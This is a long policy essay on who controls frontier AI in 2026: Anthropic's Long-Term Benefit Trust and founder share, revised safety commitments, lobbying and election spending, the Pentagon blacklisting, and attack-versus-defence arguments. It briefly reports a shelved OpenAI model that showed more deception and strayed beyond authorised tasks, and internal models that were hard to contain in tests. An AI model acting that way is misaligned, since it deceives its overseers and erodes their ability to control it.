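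That status mainly protects directors who want to put the public first. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites experts who say the company has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit, so the general public cannot sue even though it is the intended beneficiary.

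Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The lawyers who designed it explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees hold Class T shares, a special class that lets them elect a growing number of directors. They now elect four of the seven. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They also get advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

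Anthropic's trustees have indirect power. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the company's securities filing that says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors who would stop a decision.

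In October 2026 the trustees' appointees on the board were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's first members included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who left in 2024 for a government post. People with experience of large institutions may well be better at resisting a chief executive, but they will find it harder to tell when the company's technical staff are wrong.

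### Who can overrule the trustees

A large enough supermajority of shareholders has always been able to change or end Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the company has never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders dislike. Fried considers this provision the best part of the design, because trustees who fear dismissal will not go too far. Both think the provision restrains trustees, but Fried wants to protect investors from reckless trustees, while the other critic wants trustees who can defy investors.

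Outsiders had trouble checking how shareholders could override the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a pseudonymous writer called loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had still not published that agreement in early October 2026, three years after announcing the trust.

The trust has also weakened itself by leaving a board seat empty. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust no longer controlled a majority of the board, as it was meant to. Under the rules before the share offering, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie between the two groups.

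### What the share offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), calls the company's structure "novel". Anthropic now has five classes of shares. The most important here is Class F, a single new share held by a company that seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. It pays nothing, and issuing more shares cannot dilute it.

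*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep this control. They have pledged to give away 80%. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven can decide how to cast the vote, so the Amodei siblings need only two allies. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share votes as the public shareholders do. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

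Before the offering, investors elected one of the three remaining directors and holders of common stock elected the Amodeis. Now the founders can choose all three. If a shareholder supermajority can still abolish the trust, and the founders' share counts towards it, any such supermajority would need their support. The offering therefore protected the trust from outside investors but made it more dependent on the founders.

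Anthropic's employees can also get a vote on one of the trust's four directors, known as the "designated" director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct, and let employees vote instead. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. If the employees side with it, the trust can count on only three of the seven seats. The founders elect another three, so the designated director could decide votes on which the two sides split. Employees brought Altman back at OpenAI, and Anthropic has in effect given its own employees a formal vote. They may also feel more loyal to a founder than to trustees they have seldom met. They might equally side with the trust against a reckless management, but the process has not yet been tested.

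### What Amodei says about this power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei includes a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use AI to dominate the world. He admits that this is awkward for the head of an AI company to say, but points out that AI companies have the data centres, the models and the expertise, and that some of them talk to many millions of people every day and could manipulate them. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders from things like fraud, is unlikely to be adequate. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to do things such as stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accounting for it.

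In November 2025, a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic who had elected him and Sam Altman to make decisions about AI. He answered, "No one. Honestly, no one."

Less than a year later his company gave him and six colleagues a voting majority, saying they were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That decision is consistent with his essay if the main danger comes from shareholders who want quick profits, but harder to reconcile with the danger the essay describes, which comes from the people in charge. Under the filing he remains subject to the trust and cannot use the founders' voting share on his own, so he is more constrained than many technology founders. But he helped design these constraints, and people outside the company had no say in them.

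### Promises about safety

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared setting off a race. This put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the race began anyway, and Claude followed in March 2023. At the time, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. By 2026 it was building some of the most capable models in the world, without ever having clearly announced that its early restraint had ended. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI.

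In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up with the models' dangers. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this commitment. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed on. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

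Kaplan's reasoning is sensible for one company, but it produces a weak rule. If every developer adopted it, only the leader would have to stop, and any developer could avoid stopping by concluding that another was ahead. Anthropic's recent plans also depend on what other developers do. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally, but will carry out the rest of its proposals for pacing frontier development only if the whole industry does.

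OpenAI's record is similar. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders left in May 2024, one of them complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI publicly revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

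Both companies also restricted criticism from former employees. OpenAI released most of its former employees from non-disparagement agreements in 2024, after journalists exposed the practice. Anthropic then acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them. According to a critic's summary posted below *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic had concealed these clauses, a co-founder had described them untruthfully, and the company backed down only after OpenAI was criticized. Anthropic did concede that the practice conflicted with its mission.

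### Releases that safety concerns held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and has said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

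OpenAI gave up a major product launch while its competitors were releasing models. This is probably the best recent evidence that an internal safeguard can constrain an AI company. But nobody outside OpenAI could have required this, and the delay before the next model was short.

Anthropic has partly held back some models. On 9 November 2026 it released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, for general use with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos 5.2, for approved organisations. Anthropic loses some customers this way, though fewer than if it withheld the model altogether.

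### Staff who left and staff who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded in a personal capacity, putting the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but judging current models to be low-risk. His response does not address Coxon's objection to how the companies behave, which anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate has even more reason to care about.

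By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The shelved model supports the claim about slowing down, but one cautious decision doesn't show that the culture is healthy, and Robinson was well placed to see how staff treated the evidence behind the reports.

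Two resignations are weak evidence about companies with thousands of staff, and unhappy people are more likely to leave and speak out. But Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, found similar worries among current employees. It reported in November that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

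OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, and it matters for power as well as safety. If a company keeps its best model to itself, the public avoids some misuse, but the company gains the exclusive access that worries Forethought, and a promise not to release a dangerous model does not prevent that.

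The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff in October to leave the leading companies. If they do, the remaining staff will object less. Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic depended on people inside being able to share evidence of danger and support restraint. The employees who spoke to Axios did some of this anonymously, but the resignations suggest that others no longer believed they could do enough from inside.

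### Competition or drift

Competition may have forced the companies to break their promises even though the aims of the people involved never changed. Or those aims may have drifted as the companies became rich and powerful. If competition were the whole explanation, the companies should mainly have abandoned promises they couldn't keep without losing ground to rivals.

| Promise | What happened | Would keeping it have cost much in the race? |
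|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would cap investors' returns | Changed openly in 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI's nonprofit would stay in control | Held, after state officials intervened | Somewhat |
| OpenAI would help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI | Never invoked | Yes |
| OpenAI would give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team | Lapsed | Yes |
| Anthropic would avoid speeding up AI progress | Lapsed | Yes |
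| Anthropic would pause if safeguards fell behind | Changed openly in 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic's trust would elect most of the board | Held formally, with a seat empty for months | No |

Most of the cases in the table fit the competition explanation. The companies gave up expensive promises, and in several cases they cited their rivals as the reason. The need for money put similar pressure on them. Fried observes that once OpenAI needed outside funds, it had to settle for the best structure available instead of the ideal one.

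Competition explains other parts of the record less well. Anthropic would not have fallen behind its competitors by publishing the trust agreement or filling an empty seat, and neither company needed to silence former employees to build a good model. These failures look more like the ordinary habits of organisations that no longer expect anyone to check. Competition also does not clearly explain the founders' voting share. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and was making a profit, so it was not desperate for investors, although it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. The founders would answer that the share lets them put safety ahead of profit, which is true, but it would be just as useful to them if they had come to enjoy being in charge.

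Competition is a weaker excuse for these companies than for most. Their founders entered the race because they thought less careful people were already in it, so they knew when they made their promises that rivals would put pressure on them. Each company now counts the other among those rivals. The two explanations can also both be true. Like the party officials Robert Michels described, a company's leaders can put its survival first with the best intentions. Leaders who think the world is safer with their company at the frontier of AI can justify almost any concession that keeps it there, and their staff may never notice their own aims changing.

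Competition seems to explain most of the changes to the safety promises, while drift in the companies' aims seems to explain more of the secrecy and neglect. These explanations call for different remedies. Rules that bind every developer would let a sincere company keep its promises without falling behind, and Amodei writes that government action of this kind will be necessary. If a company's aims had changed, its leaders would have reason to weaken such rules, so the rules would help much less.

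## Who influences AI policy now

Only governments can make rules that bind every AI developer. Companies, donors, advocates and officials are all trying to shape those rules, but their efforts don't always give them influence. An executive can meet the president without changing policy, and a donor can spend millions on candidates who lose. Access and spending are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that either changed a decision. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the leading companies have their headquarters.

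### Lunch at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump had lunch with the leaders of much of the AI industry, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the chief executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*). Six companies signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

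Amodei had asked that month for the leading companies to slow down, but Trump promised on the day of the lunch never to "stifle" AI. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The result was much closer to Sacks's position. Amodei took part on the same terms as his competitors, but four days earlier an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist his company.

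### Lobbying

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

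Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. According to Financial Times figures summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google and Microsoft spent more, at about $6.5 million and $5 million, but their spending has barely risen from earlier years.

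These are tiny sums for such companies. Anthropic's half-year total was less than 0.003% of the $131 billion it had on hand before its share offering.

Anthropic favours more regulation than OpenAI does and outspent it on lobbying by more than half. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was therefore not quite right when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Anthropic is also a business with contracts to win, and the spending totals don't show how much of its lobbyists' time went on safety and how much on the company's quarrel with the Pentagon.

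### The midterm elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leading figures donated over $180 million before the election. That total includes gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors, and money that the recipients had not necessarily spent.

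Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition has a limited effect, because the donation can free up the nonprofit's other money for politics.

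Their biggest fight was over a seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's slightly lower count is $21.3 million, about 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores without getting an opponent of regulation into the seat, and the winner was probably acceptable to Public First.

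The networks were more cautious afterwards. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Most Republicans either network backed in close races also lost, but Democrats did well generally that year, so this is weak evidence about the effect of AI money. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

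A network's overall win rate would be poor evidence either way. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, the model for the AI networks, had a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which it backed the likely winner, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Such funds can also work by frightening legislators who never become targets. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from this fear. A legislator who drops an AI bill may leave no record of why, so the election results could understate what Leading the Future achieved. But the fear should fade if the fund keeps losing, and its attacks can draw attention to what it opposes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It also reports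 that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

### Paying for staff in government

Unelected philanthropists can influence policy by paying the salaries of people who work in government offices. Congress has few technical experts, so an adviser who understands AI can end up drafting hearing questions or parts of a bill.

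In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Critics told Politico that the programme steered lawmakers away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards speculative catastrophes and licensing rules that would suit the leading companies. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

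Horizon replied that it was not an effective altruist organisation and did not give its fellows a policy agenda. But if it selected people who already shared its funders' concerns, it would have little need to give them one. Funding policy fellows is neither new nor unique to AI safety. Politico reported that December that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a long-established scientific society. If Horizon had closed, offices that wanted help with AI might have relied more on the companies.

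Congress could remove much of this difficulty by paying for its own experts. Until it does, voters can reasonably ask who pays the person advising their representative. Publishing each fellow's funder and host office would answer that question, but would not show whether the fellow's advice made a difference.

Open Philanthropy's funding of the RAND Corporation, a large policy institute, is an unusually well-documented case of philanthropic influence. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico reported that RAND staff helped draft parts of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October, including a requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The order was in effect for fifteen months, until President Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

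### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when firms or groups control the regulator or rules meant to restrain them. His claim is that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to get rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

A safety rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would take 5% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million but only 0.05% from one that earns $10 billion. A large company might therefore welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

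Amodei answered that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California law his company had supported, exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. The exemption is a good reply to the charge about start-ups, but the law could still favor Anthropic over some large rivals. Anthropic already published a safety policy of the kind the law requires, so complying took it less work than it took a large rival without one. The law can still be a good one even if it was easy for Anthropic to support.

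The charge of capture fits other safety advocates less well, because a foundation or a fellow does not sell AI models. Critics who accuse them of capture are really objecting to unaccountable influence, which needs a different remedy, such as disclosure. The same objection applies to Leading the Future, whose donors include some of the people the rules would apply to. A company can gain as much from a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws as from a strict law that burdens its rivals.

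Within a few months in 2026, one federal department blacklisted Anthropic and another forced its best models off the market, so if the company was trying to capture the federal government, it failed badly.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the terms. Amodei refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates of the dispute from a later court opinion.

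Hegseth and Trump then declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. They ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A caterer at an army base, for example, could not have used Claude for its accounts. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said preserved similar limits.

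The courts have split over the government's response. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

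Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

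The Pentagon has a reasonable democratic argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can dismiss a president, and Amodei says that nobody elected him. Anthropic may know better than Hegseth what its models can safely do but, as David Estlund argues, expertise alone doesn't give someone authority over others.

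However, the executive's own lawyers largely decide at first which uses are lawful, and a court may never review their opinion if the programme is secret. A supplier's refusal is then one of the few checks left, much like a soldier's or an official's. Thayer's own distinction also counts against the government's actions. Anthropic declined some of the Pentagon's business, and Hegseth could have gone to another supplier without forbidding unrelated companies to buy from Anthropic.

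### A voluntary system with consequences

The administration also gained a say over which models companies release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to count as "covered", and give the government access to it up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

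Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users until July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the action apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials had not run a formal test or agreed beforehand on what would make a model too dangerous. Because the government was already fighting Anthropic, the article says it was hard to tell whether officials feared the models or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

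The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But according to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department does not count potential access alone. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had itself rescinded that rule in May 2025.

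OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. A licensing system makes a company get permission before it acts and penalises it for acting without permission. The order provides a way to ask permission, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed what could happen to a company that had not satisfied the government. Suppose waiting for a review costs a developer $100 million and a forced withdrawal would cost it $1 billion. Even if no law requires it, asking first is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of withdrawal by more than ten percentage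 points.

Just Security argued that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system that lacks a plausible basis in statute. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and a developer that will want the government's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike. The government's power here is arbitrary by the republican standard Philip Pettit defends, even if officials have so far used it sensibly.

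The government can now stop a dangerous AI release, as some safety advocates wanted, though on terms few of them would have chosen. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that even a well-intentioned regulatory choke point becomes a political tool for the next administration. That warning applies at least as well to a choke point that was built in a hurry and kept secret.

### Brussels and London

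The European Union relies more on legislation. Its AI Act of 2024 puts binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften a draft of the Act. Late that year, France and Germany, which had AI start-ups of their own to protect, tried to replace the binding duties with self-regulation. They won some concessions, but the duties survived. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main rules. Constantin (2026) judges in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon could not take the same form in Europe.

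People who worry about extreme risks have had unusually good access to the British government, though this has not yet led to a general AI law. In 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, and hired researchers from the field and from AI companies. The institute tests leading models before release by agreement with the developers, but it can't block them. Britain also limits what parties and outside groups may spend on election campaigns, so a British version of Leading the Future could not simply outspend everyone else.

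### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed experts about AI and global power between April 30 and June 16, 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. The council emailed the survey to its own members and those of a network of allied institutes. Among respondents who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were at least 65. Only 39% rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. The results describe what a well-connected, mostly American group expects, not what experts worldwide expect.

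Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that three quarters of the experts expect non-state actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035. Nearly 70% think AI companies will gain more than any other such actor, and only 5% believe domestic institutions are keeping pace with AI. The experts named regulatory capture as a top concern, along with lost jobs and democratic backsliding, but CFR did not publish a percentage for it. The concern about capture is that AI companies will gain power over the governments that oversee them, which is broader than Sacks's complaint about one company.

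The council's members split over whether the ability to build frontier AI will stay with two or three actors (46%) or spread to dozens (54%). Of those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The narrow majority expecting it to spread may therefore partly reflect the members' ages.

Most of the survey period fell before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on June 12, so few respondents could have taken that action into account. The action is a good reason to doubt that only the companies will gain leverage. When the companies' leaders joined the heads of government at the G7 summit in France that June, two of Anthropic's models were unavailable because the department objected to them.

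### Who gains when safety-minded people stay out

The claim that somebody else will hold the power if safety advocates don't is partly right. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI took the business within a day. Without Public First, Leading the Future would have spent its $8.1 million in New York unopposed. Congressional offices that can't get a fellow from a foundation can get one with a company's support. In each case, those who gain when safety advocates stay away are mostly companies and investors who want fewer rules.

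Although someone else took the contract, Anthropic's refusal had more effect than a person has by staying in office and signing whatever arrives. It made the limits on military AI public, brought them before two courts, and gave OpenAI a reason to say that it had kept similar ones.

The claim is wrong about the government's new control over model releases, a power nobody had before June 2026. Officials created this power, and Anthropic may have contributed by building models whose hacking ability alarmed them. A safety-minded company that builds a more dangerous model to keep its influence can give others a reason to take new powers, and they may use those powers in ways the company dislikes.

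Safety advocates have changed some policies, most clearly through Biden's order and state laws. After safety groups campaigned for SB 53 and Anthropic endorsed it, California passed the bill in 2025. It makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with the law that Bores co-wrote. Both laws are weaker than the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 after heavy industry opposition. The advocates' influence on the 2026 executive order is less certain. Officials who worry about safety wanted something like it, but the government might have acted anyway once it saw what the new models could do.

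Safety advocates contributed to these changes by helping to write public rules that elected politicians could accept, weaken or reject. They did not have to control a government or outspend their opponents. Political spending has achieved much less for either side so far, though the new Congress has not yet voted on anything. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and still wants Congress to override the state laws.

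## Whether many holders do better than few

The political fights over AI in 2026 were mostly about which company or department should have power. How many people should share that power is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much harm one bad power-holder could do and whether many holders would make a better future than a few.

People also mean different things by sharing power over AI. Sharing access lets many people run powerful models themselves, and almost all the danger in spreading power comes from this. Sharing decisions gives many people a say in what developers build and what the rules are. Sharing proceeds spreads the wealth that AI produces. Each can happen without the others. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, can run it but has no say in what the developer builds next. A household that receives a dividend from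 AI profits may have neither access nor a say.

### Attack and defence

A technology favours offence if attacking takes fewer resources than stopping the attack, and defence if the reverse is true. Thick walls favoured defence until cannon could knock them down. One more malicious person with powerful AI is a nuisance where defence has the advantage, but could cause a catastrophe where offence does.

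The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for worrying about offence in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that people could instead have made one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have leaked or someone abroad would have rediscovered it, and many cities would have burned.

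His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something as bad. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

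Even a tiny residual can matter. If it includes one person in ten million, it contains about 800 of the world's eight billion people. If all 800 tried to use an easy weapon and defences stopped 99.9% of attempts, there would still be about a 55% chance that at least one succeeded.

Bostrom thinks that only constant worldwide surveillance would give general protection against weapons this easy to make. Narrower measures could deal with particular dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. Even the possibility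 that the hypothesis is true is a problem for people who want everyone to have powerful AI, because general protection would require an authority that watches everyone.

### Protection without a protector

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, hopes to avoid the need for such an authority. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, and choosing ones that don't give more power to a central body. This is partly because he thinks democratic and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, in his view, either the strongest end up in charge or somebody offers protection and stays in power permanently.

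He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that detects the new virus, buildings already filter their air, and hospitals can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they are infected. With the filters, this reduces spread until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out without anyone ordering a lockdown.

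Central control can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Buterin points out that government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which argued that air filters and vaccines might be ready in fifty years but superintelligence could arrive in six. He proposes legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a disaster, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If liability were too weak, industrial AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Refusing to sign would cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The approval would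 cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to shut down one rival.

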